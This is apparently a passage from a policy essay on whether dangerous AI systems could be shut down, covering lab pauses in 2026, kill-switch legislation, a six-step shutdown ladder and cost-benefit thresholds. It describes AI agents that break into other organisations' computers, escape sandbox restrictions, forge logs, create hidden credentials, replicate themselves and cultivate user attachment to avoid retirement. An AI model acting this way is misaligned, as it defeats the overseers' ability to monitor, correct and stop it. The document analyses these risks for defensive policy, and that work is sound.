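OpenAI ran something like a large, unplanned version of these experiments on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users liked GPT-4o's warm and often flattering manner. Users protested online, and some wrote that they had lost a friend, a partner or their main source of comfort. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back, and paying customers soon had it again.

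OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, this was probably several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again. By then several families had sued OpenAI over deaths they blamed on the model, but other users remained loyal to it.

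As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o did nothing to organise these protests. Its users defended it because they were fond of it, and they delayed its retirement by about six months. Such a delay would hardly matter if the period of dependence were forty-five years, but it would be a tenth of a five-year period. A machine that wanted to keep running could also encourage such attachment deliberately.

The case is only weak evidence of what would happen in an emergency. OpenAI had not claimed that GPT-4o was trying to escape human control, and restoring it for paying customers was good business. The company also eventually withdrew the model. Altman would probably have found the protests easier to resist if he had believed that the model was about to take over other people's computers.

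### If the machine might be conscious

Some people might hesitate on principle, because they think a machine that begs for its life could be conscious. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) argue that this is a mistake. They imagine a world with only one working plug, where they would unplug an AI that says it is conscious and afraid of death in order to power the incubator of a premature baby who cannot say anything.

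Bekkers and Ciaunica argue on metaphysical grounds that switching off an AI harms no one. Their view, which they call biological idealism, holds that experience is fundamental to reality and that only a living body that maintains itself can be a conscious subject. They reject the assumption, held by many researchers, that a mind depends on carrying out the right computations, whatever the hardware. On their view, an AI can imitate fear but cannot feel it. They think the real danger is that people will spend scarce energy and concern on machines at the expense of the living.

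*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues instead that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or matter morally for another reason, and that companies should prepare for this. David Chalmers, who was reluctant to switch off a simulation for similar reasons, co-wrote the paper.

Most people who take machine consciousness seriously would also save the baby, so that example does not settle the dispute. The argument about suppression doesn't depend on settling it. People may use force in self-defence against other human beings, who are certainly conscious, so they could be justified in stopping a dangerous machine even if it had feelings. Possible consciousness is a reason to look for the least harmful way of stopping it, such as pausing the program and keeping its files. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to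 preserve the files of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Under such a promise, an operator, unlike Bartneck's participants, would not have to erase the machine permanently.

A forecast depends more on what people believe about the machine than on whether they are right. Operators who think a program is suffering may hesitate to shut it down even if Bekkers and Ciaunica are correct.

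### What people tell pollsters

Opinion polls suggest widespread support for caution. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey of Americans, 63% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. One in five thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

These answers are compatible, because somebody can oppose the creation of sentient machines and also want people to treat them well if they exist. Such a person would vote for the ban before anyone built the machine and might oppose switching it off afterwards. Polls about bans may therefore overstate how many people would support a shutdown.

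In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that 64% of American adults thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

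Gallup's question mentions slower development as a drawback, but that is easy to accept because it means going without products that nobody has yet. None of these questions is about giving up a system that does people's accounts or keeps them company. For this report, it would be more useful to describe a popular AI service to people, tell them that experts are divided about whether it is dangerous, and ask whether the government should turn it off tomorrow.

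Still, the polls show that a government that acted against a dangerous machine would probably have public support at first. That support could shorten *d* if the government wanted to act.

### A ban as a way to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) considers several ways humanity might survive the development of AI. In one, called the "cultural plateau", AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity because people ban the research that would make it that powerful.

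Proposed bans vary in severity. The mildest would permit fairly powerful systems but nothing more powerful, though that line is hard to draw. A stricter ban would cover all machine learning, and the strictest would cover computer programming. Governments could enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by monitoring the specialised chips that large models need. A taboo like the one against human cloning might also help.

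Cappelen and colleagues raise three objections to the idea that this will happen:

- People do not agree that AI threatens their existence. The paper quotes an interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that industries can bend to the state's will in an emergency, but "Right now, we don't have an emergency."
- Companies and governments have a lot to gain from powerful AI. As people build it into their economies and private lives, it also becomes harder to remove.
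- AI development is a race. A company that wins collects most of the reward but bears only part of the risk, and a company that drops out leaves its rivals running.

They have in mind a worldwide ban that lasts for thousands of years, which is much more demanding than shutting down one machine. People can stop one machine without banning the technology, and they have to keep it off only while it is dangerous. The objection about a race is therefore weaker against a single shutdown, but it becomes stronger again when there are many machines to stop. The other two objections apply almost unchanged to the people who own a dangerous machine.

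Cappelen and colleagues suggest that accidents might overcome the objections. An accident can convince people that a danger is real and show them what to ban. It is more likely to do so if it is large, an AI clearly caused it, and nobody can dismiss it as a fault that a small change would fix. But the largest and most persuasive accidents are also the least likely to happen.

The incidents of 2026 were poor candidates by these standards. AI agents clearly caused them, but they did limited damage, and the companies could present them as security failures that better monitoring would prevent. They still moved some politicians to act. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for a similar ban in the US Congress. By early October no government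 had enacted such a ban.

The historical precedents for such bans are mixed. Cappelen and colleagues mention the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the development of passenger airships, and the Three Mile Island accident, which held back American nuclear power although it injured nobody. They slightly overstate the second case, since two reactors begun long afterwards opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. They also point out that air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, yet people have not banned cars or most sources of air pollution.

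Two critics of the paper, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, put more hope in unemployment, because they thought rapid automation might cause enough unrest to bring about a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automating a whole field. The Luddites, who opposed textile machines in nineteenth-century England, failed. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, partly because of worries about automation, but this gives little reason to hope for a broader ban.

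Unrest also tends to have little influence abroad. Cappelen and colleagues note that discontented workers in the United States do little to influence policy in China, and that a country that kept AI while others gave it up could expect to grow faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that states want AI that serves their own interests, and that the most powerful systems will probably come from states seeking international influence. Such a state might regard its own dangerous machine as an asset even if it would see a similar one in another country as a threat.

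### Technologies that societies refused

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and values it at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Large countries and global organisations have nevertheless not pursued it.

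Human reproductive cloning, which would produce a child with the same genes as an existing person, is a more familiar example. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and three decades later nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Safety is part of the reason. *The Immoral Research That Would be Required to Make "Reproductive Cloning" Safe*, an opinion piece in First Things, says nearly all scientists agree not to try it because cloned animals have had so many miscarriages and birth defects. Its writer suspects they would change their minds if those problems were solved.

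The safety problems with cloning have shrunk, but there has been no rush to clone people. *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, a book chapter on the ethics of cloning, mentions a 2020 study that produced healthy cloned macaque monkeys. A few healthy monkeys do not show that cloning would be safe for humans, but one might have expected more interest in it if safety had been the only obstacle.

People also have very little reason to clone anybody. Genetic Literacy Project's *Will "common sense" keep us from making human clones?* quotes the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge: "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it." People who cannot conceive usually have other ways to become parents. Researchers can clone animals to improve livestock, or clone cells to treat disease, so they can do most of the useful work without cloning people. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and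 the Case for Action*, which argues against cloning, reports overwhelming public opposition and broad agreement between America's two main parties.

A country that refuses to clone people also doesn't fall behind a country that does, because even a very gifted clone starts as a baby and would need about twenty years to become useful to an army or economy.

Almost none of this is true of a near-human machine. It could do valuable work on its first day, its owner would profit, and rivals could gain an advantage within months. A forum comment on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar contrast with nuclear power. A company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later, so politicians would find it harder to win support for strict rules. Geoengineering is a better test than cloning because so much money is at stake, but a cooler climate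 benefits everybody and nobody can charge the world for it.

Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* goes further and claims that physical constraints and economic incentives have already determined roughly which technologies humanity will develop. Mechanize considers agents that fully replace human workers inevitable because they are far more useful than tools that only assist workers. Mechanize is a company with a commercial interest in automating work, and its claim is too strong, since politics plainly affected how much nuclear power countries built. But its point about agents is important. If tools that could not act on their own did nearly all the valuable work, societies would lose as little by refusing near-human agents as they did by refusing cloned children. They would lose more if agents added much more value than those tools.

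### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the developers showed some willingness to stop after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training of new models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI added that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

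OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got past its internet restrictions on the 20th, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

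Employees also pressed for restraint in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their opinion may matter more than the public's, because a company needs its own engineers to train a model and shut it down.

These decisions are much better evidence for the Will premise than the laboratories' refusal to pause in 2023. Companies in an expensive race gave up time and a product launch because of something their own machines had done. They acted without a court order, and OpenAI did so more than once. But they chose when to stop and when to start again, and they mainly gave up progress on future models. Withdrawing a product that thousands of businesses already relied on would be harder.

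The pauses also seem to have been temporary, because OpenAI has since reported on a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Resuming development may be reasonable if the company fixed the problems in the meantime.

Anthropic had weakened its formal commitment to pause in February 2026, when a new version of its safety policy took effect without an earlier pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by one careful company may hand the lead to a less careful one, but every company that is level with its rivals can use this argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic's pauses in August show that it could still halt some of its work without the pledge, but they were limited, and other companies were having similar problems at the time.

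President Trump has been less willing to slow AI. He said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and a few days later the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI. On the day of that vow, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. His remarks concern the industry as a whole, and he might still order the shutdown of one machine that was attacking hospitals. But he might hesitate over a machine that most experts thought dangerous but that had not yet done obvious harm. If its developer refused to stop it, the government would be the main institution able to force a shutdown.

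### Twenty projects

Societies would succeed in shutting down dangerous machines only if every organisation that built one stopped it. Suppose that 20 projects each build one, and that each machine has a 0.95 probability of being stopped, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are stopped is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36, which leaves a probability of about 0.64 that at least one keeps running.

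| Number of projects | All stopped, if each chance is 95% | All stopped, if each chance is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

To be 95% sure of stopping all 20, people would need about a 99.7% chance of stopping each one. The calculation covers only projects whose machines are dangerous. If only 4 of the 20 were dangerous, and people had a 95% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all 4 would be about 81%. A machine that keeps running also might not become self-sustaining, because people may get another chance to stop it.

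In reality, the cases would not be independent, because one accident may alarm every government and company at once. Suppose the world is equally likely to be alarmed or complacent, and each machine is stopped with a probability of 0.99 if the world is alarmed and 0.91 if it is complacent. The average for each project is still 0.95, but the probability that all 20 are stopped rises from 36% to about 48%. If either all the projects were stopped or none were, it would be 95%.

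Competition can have the opposite effect. Each project that stops leaves more customers and power to those that continue, so the last one has the strongest reason to go on. In an extreme case, exactly one of the 20 projects always continues, and each is equally likely to be that one. Each project still has a 95% chance of being stopped, but the probability that all 20 are stopped is zero.

Honest mistakes can produce a similar result. If 20 projects separately judge how dangerous their machines are, the one that underestimates the danger most is the most likely to continue. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when there is a strong taboo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, although most scientists in his field thought nobody should do this yet.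 A Chinese court sent him to prison only after the girls were born.

Governments and companies can make a shutdown more likely by sharing evidence of danger, so that a warning in one laboratory reaches all the others, and by agreeing in advance to stop together, so that nobody gains by being the last to continue. They can also reduce the number of projects. If each project independently had a 95% chance of being stopped, going from 20 projects to 5 would raise the probability of stopping them all from 36% to 77%.

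## Whether a shutdown could be carried out, and at what cost

The Ability premise is that people who decided to stop a dangerous machine could reach it and stop it, and that *s*, the time this takes, would be short enough. This could be harder than switching off an ordinary computer, because an AI system may run in dozens of buildings that belong to other companies, and most of the people who want it stopped will have no right to enter any of them.

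Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough.

They take their definition of loss of control from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). The definition covers situations in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It excludes a criminal's misuse of a model, because someone can still order the model's owner to act.

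### Six steps up to a power cut

Colgan and his co-authors arrange the possible responses in six steps, with cutting the power last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials, voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | It has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
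| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Companies that carry internet traffic, the exchanges where networks meet, operators of shared data centres | Many private firms have to act, one missed route is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
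| 6. Cut its grid power | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The first two steps have already shown weaknesses. Colgan and colleagues note that agents under test may be able to get around monitoring, and that some have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

The third step is probably what most people mean by switching an AI off. It works well if the developer runs every copy. It does much less if anyone can download the model's files, because the developer can stop only its own copies.

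The sixth step matters only if the others fail, and Colgan and colleagues describe four ways they could. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or might be unable to act. The machine might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable machine could cause any of these by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would otherwise stop it, so Colgan and colleagues think an adversarial system would try to make all four happen together.

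How much safety the ladder provides depends heavily on whether its steps can fail together. Suppose each of the first five steps has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 0.24%. But if the machine also has a 10% chance of defeating all five at once, say by taking over the accounts of the people who run them, that chance rises to a little over 10%. Adding more steps of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

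### A machine in a rented data centre

Colgan and his co-authors think officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, but are more interested in a middle-range case. In that case, a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable computers, but its developer cannot shut it down.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space for their computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the model's developer no control over the agent or its hardware, so the third step fails.

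Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, and nobody has a full list of them, so the second step fails. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people defending against it. Throughout, it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

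Parts of this scenario already happened in some form in the break-ins of 2026. Keeping up convincing false logs for weeks is more speculative. The data-centre operator might also stop the attacks on hospitals by disconnecting the firm's computers, but it would first have to believe that a paying customer with clean records was responsible.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the machine. Officials would need to know which building to cut off. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the buildings that could house a runaway system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the ones that could have produced it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and it likewise names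 attribution as a key need.

Cutting grid power could also fail to shut down a data centre because of its backup generators. Customers pay data centres to keep running through power cuts, and the generators start whether a storm or a government caused the cut. Backup power has kept data centres running through recent outages in Virginia, the centre of the American industry. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes a substation fire in the summer of 2025 that left data centres in Loudoun County on backup power for several days. ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a line failure outside Washington that made lights flicker as far away as Chicago. Data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors produce, switched to backup within about 30 seconds.

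Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 12 data centre projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, plan to rely mainly on power generated on site. The government could not stop these by disconnecting them from the grid, but they would still need fuel. Their power supply is not especially robust either. At one small off-grid site in Virginia, the gas turbines failed for 24 hours and the operator had to fall back on diesel.

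The law is another obstacle. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route if private firms will not act voluntarily, and they call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. An American judge can issue a temporary order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. But someone has to bring the case, name the right company and produce evidence, which the agent in the example has been falsifying.

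These obstacles matter a great deal to a hospital under attack, but less to the argument about suppression. If the machine depends on people for five years, they can spend three weeks in court and another week waiting for the diesel to run out, and still shut it down in time, provided it stays where it is.

Colgan and colleagues raise the more serious problem for the Ability premise in a footnote. Cutting the power is unlikely to work, they say, if a system can set itself up on other computers faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. They add that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. The self-replication tests don't show this for the most capable models, which need specialised chips. But a machine could survive a shutdown by running in a few other data centres, provided that nobody found them all.

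### Narrow and broad switches

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes levels at which people could intervene, from the chips and buildings to the software and the networks through which an AI acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical means to carry out a shutdown order and may not be the developer.

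Each level also has narrow and broad switches. Someone can block a single network address or cut the connections between many, and can disconnect one chip in a data centre or the whole building. Cutting the power to one rack of computers may therefore do less damage than withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use, although the ladder can make any step involving electricity seem drastic.

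The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the developer can close the account or block the address. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures by companies that have never worked together. Before giving an order, officials would have to know where the incident was coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who could carry it out and how to contact them.

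Societies would also have to check that the shutdown had worked, which may be the hardest part. A machine that appears inactive might be off, or it might be running somewhere else. When OpenAI's agents lost their message board, they soon built another, and anyone who checked only the first would have thought the problem was solved.

### If the machine has spread around the world

In work for RAND, Michael Vermeer examined three ways in which the United States might, in theory, act alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread across the globe. It could detonate a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the internet worldwide, or use a specialised AI against the rogue one.

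Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises assessments of three ways to stop an AI, none of which was judged reliable. An electromagnetic pulse could do catastrophic damage to people and might provoke nuclear retaliation. Shutting down the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it has no centre, and the attempt would devastate the economy. Sending another AI after the first is also very uncertain, and people would have to trust the second AI with access to much of the world's computing.

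Another weakness of the first two options is that people would rely on the same electricity and networks as the machine, and need them for food, water and medicine. A city without power or communications for months would probably do worse than the machine, which might recover even if only a few of its computers survived. Butler's remark about servitude to machines applies more strongly here than it did to the steam engines of 1863.

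These verdicts aren't evidence against more limited measures, which Vermeer deliberately left out. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that the impossible cases require investing in resilience immediately, so that an AI has fewer systems it can attack. A near-human machine with copies in thirty data centres seems to be one of the costly cases, because each data centre has an operator and can be physically entered, even if finding all thirty takes months.

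### What the law allows in December 2026

As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor California has given officials a specific power to order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system, though several politicians want to create one.

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop its system from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

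The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- an AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its makers or operators did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

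After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that one of these had happened and order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

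If a company earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a system, or $20 million a day, shutting the system down would lose it more revenue than the maximum fine for refusing. But the government could also take the company to court, and few executives would want to defend keeping a dangerous machine running for the money.

The bill has gaps. It excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began during a test involving an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill would probably also miss the middle-range case, because the mid-sized firm would earn too little from its agent to qualify, and the developer would qualify but have no control over the agent. Homeland Security could widen the definitions by rule, though that might take months.

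Colgan and his co-authors complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. That is a little unfair to Lieu's bill, which requires a working shutdown capability and lets the government inspect whether a company has complied. But the capability covers only what the company controls, so any copies running elsewhere would keep running even if the company complied fully.

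Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before new members arrive in January, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. Paul worried that such a broad requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. Lieu's thresholds would exempt most small programs of this kind, but a doctor whose program ran on a large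 model would still lose the use of it if the government switched that model off.

Broadband Breakfast reports that the original text of another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to a later summary from one of its sponsors, states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal ones, but no revised text has followed.

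The prospects for all of this are uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's forecast, reports interest in kill switches in both parties, but Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects progress to be difficult, partly because President Trump is opposed.

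California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that told experts to study a kill switch, among other measures. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order did not itself require companies to install one, and that in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down promptly.

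The resulting recommendations came out in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Large developers would have to show that they could shut their models down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, compared with 15 days now.

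UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to order a shutdown. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed. The proposal is not binding. The legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to pass it, and if it did so after Governor Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, took office, the bill would go to him.

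The British government has rejected the idea of a kill switch. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations in a serious emergency. They might be able to use these against a data centre, but Parliament did not write the Act with AI in mind.

A law like Lieu's or California's would shorten *s* considerably for a machine run by a large, identifiable company. That would be useful because the most capable models mostly belong to such companies. Such a law would do little about a machine that had already escaped the company's control.

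### Why stopping gets more expensive

Even when people can stop a machine, doing so may hurt them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, 2023) argues that competition pushes companies and armed forces to hand more and more work to AI. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so it loses business. As AI takes over the work, people also lose the skills they would need to take it back.

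Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors extend this to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles, that reason to serve people weakens. This can happen without any machine rebelling, and there may never be a day when shutting everything down looks obviously right. Companies that gain from AI can also use their profits to influence the rules.

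Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans. In the first year, radiologists check every result, so switching the system off would only slow them down. The hospital comes to rely on the system because it reads scans well, without the system doing anything else to cause this. By the tenth year, the hospital has half as many radiologists and three times as many scans. Switching the system off then would leave patients waiting months for a diagnosis, and some of them would die.

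Outages could also spread. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the Washington think tank American Security Project, warns that attacks on AI data centres could disrupt other critical infrastructure connected to them. It recommends spare capacity but notes that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply.

However, a society can depend on AI without depending on any one machine. If the hospital can switch to a competitor's system within a day, it loses very little when the first one is shut down, even if it employs few radiologists. The loss would be very large if there were no substitute, if people distrusted the substitutes for the same reason as the original, or if the rival systems lacked the computers to serve many new customers at once. Present shortages make that last problem quite likely.

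### When a shutdown is worth its cost

The usual rule for such decisions compares expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the machine will cause a catastrophe that a shutdown would prevent, *L* the loss averted and *C* the cost of the shutdown. People should shut the machine down if

*p* × *L* > *C*,

or, put differently, if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

Large computer and power failures give a rough idea of *C*. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Parametrix, a firm that insures against such failures, estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. The official inquiry into the North American blackout of August 2003 gave estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost to the United States. Switching off a widely used AI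 model for months could cost much more than either event.

The table uses a cost of $5.4 billion for a broad shutdown and a hundredth of that for a narrow one, the second figure being purely for comparison. The smallest loss is the damage threshold in Lieu's bill. The trillion-dollar loss is the scale of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step. The largest is the death of all 8 billion people, valued at $10 million each, a little below the figure American regulators use for a single life.

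| Loss averted | Probability that justifies a broad shutdown ($5.4 billion) | Probability that justifies a narrow one ($54 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | 54% |
| $1 trillion | 0.54% | 0.0054% |
| Everyone dies | About 1 in 15 million | About 1 in 1.5 billion |

A broad shutdown would cost far more than the $100 million of damage it would prevent, even if that damage were certain. An incident at the bill's threshold would justify a shutdown only if it were a sign of something much worse to come.

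The bottom row is less helpful than it looks because nobody can tell a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from a 1 in 150 million chance. A sufficiently worried person could assign the higher figure to almost any capable AI system, and following the rule would then mean switching all of them off permanently. Some people accept that conclusion, but they should defend it with evidence about the machines rather than with the size of *L*. The rule is most useful for the middle row, because evidence could plausibly raise or lower a probability of half a percent.

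Growing dependence also raises the threshold for a shutdown. If *C* doubled every year and nothing else changed, the threshold for averting a trillion-dollar loss would rise from 0.54% to about 17% in five years. People who would have acted on a modest suspicion at the start would by then need a much stronger one.

The chance that the shutdown works matters just as much, because it is part of *p*. If officials cut the power to a building and the machine keeps running elsewhere, they have incurred *C* and averted nothing. If a shutdown would succeed only half the time, the machine has to look twice as dangerous to justify it as it would if success were certain.

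#### False alarms

Dangerous machines are presumably rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose regulators watch 1,000 systems, of which one is dangerous. Their test catches a dangerous system 99% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5% of the time. The regulators can expect about 50 false alarms and one real one, so each alarm has about a 2% chance of being real.

With a trillion dollars at stake and a shutdown cost of $5.4 billion, a 2% chance that an alarm is real is still well above the threshold for acting. Following the rule therefore means shutting down at every alarm, at a total cost of about $275 billion. That is much less than the expected loss of a trillion dollars, but it is very hard to believe that any government would do it or that voters would allow it.

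False alarms can also make people less likely to act on later alarms. If each one reduced the chance that officials acted on the next by a tenth, and the real alarm came after 25 false ones, they would act on the real one only about 7% of the time. So a false alarm does more harm than the outage it causes. Regulators with a test this poor would do better to improve it, or to find a less disruptive response, than to follow the rule 51 times.

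### Small shutdowns and practice

People rarely have to choose between a full shutdown and doing nothing. They can suspend one account, slow a system down, remove one of its abilities or return its users to an earlier version. Under Lieu's bill, Homeland Security would consider graduated measures like these, and California's experts want officials to use the least restrictive one that works.

A narrow measure can be worth taking even if it often fails. If it costs a hundredth as much as a broad shutdown but works only a tenth as often, it is justified at a tenth of the probability of danger needed to justify the broad shutdown. With a trillion dollars at stake, people could reasonably take the narrow measure when that probability is about 0.05%, and keep the broad shutdown for cases where the narrow measure failed. Fifty false alarms at $54 million each would cost $2.7 billion, half the estimated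 cost of the CrowdStrike failure.

Practice can also make the larger shutdowns less disruptive. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off some of the company's own servers at random during working hours, so its engineers have to build a service that survives the loss. A hospital that spent one day a month without its AI system would keep its phone list up to date and find out which tasks nobody could do any more, so that it could train someone to do them.

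MIRI, a research institute, considers human extinction the likely result of present policies. Its *Summary* (2026) favours a plan called "Off Switch and Halt", which begins with building the means to stop AI before anyone needs them. People who think MIRI is far too pessimistic can still agree with this step, because preparing a shutdown costs much less than carrying one out and would also be useful after an ordinary software failure.

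But to keep practicing, the hospital has to pay people it needs only one day a month, while a rival that skips the drills can charge less. Hendrycks and his co-authors would predict that the drills gradually stop, and I see no reason why hospitals would be an exception unless regulators required them. Drills also test a system that isn't resisting. An engineer who has switched off a cooperative model a hundred times knows that the switch works and that the customers can cope, but has learned little about stopping a machine with copies elsewhere.

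### Who else might use the switch

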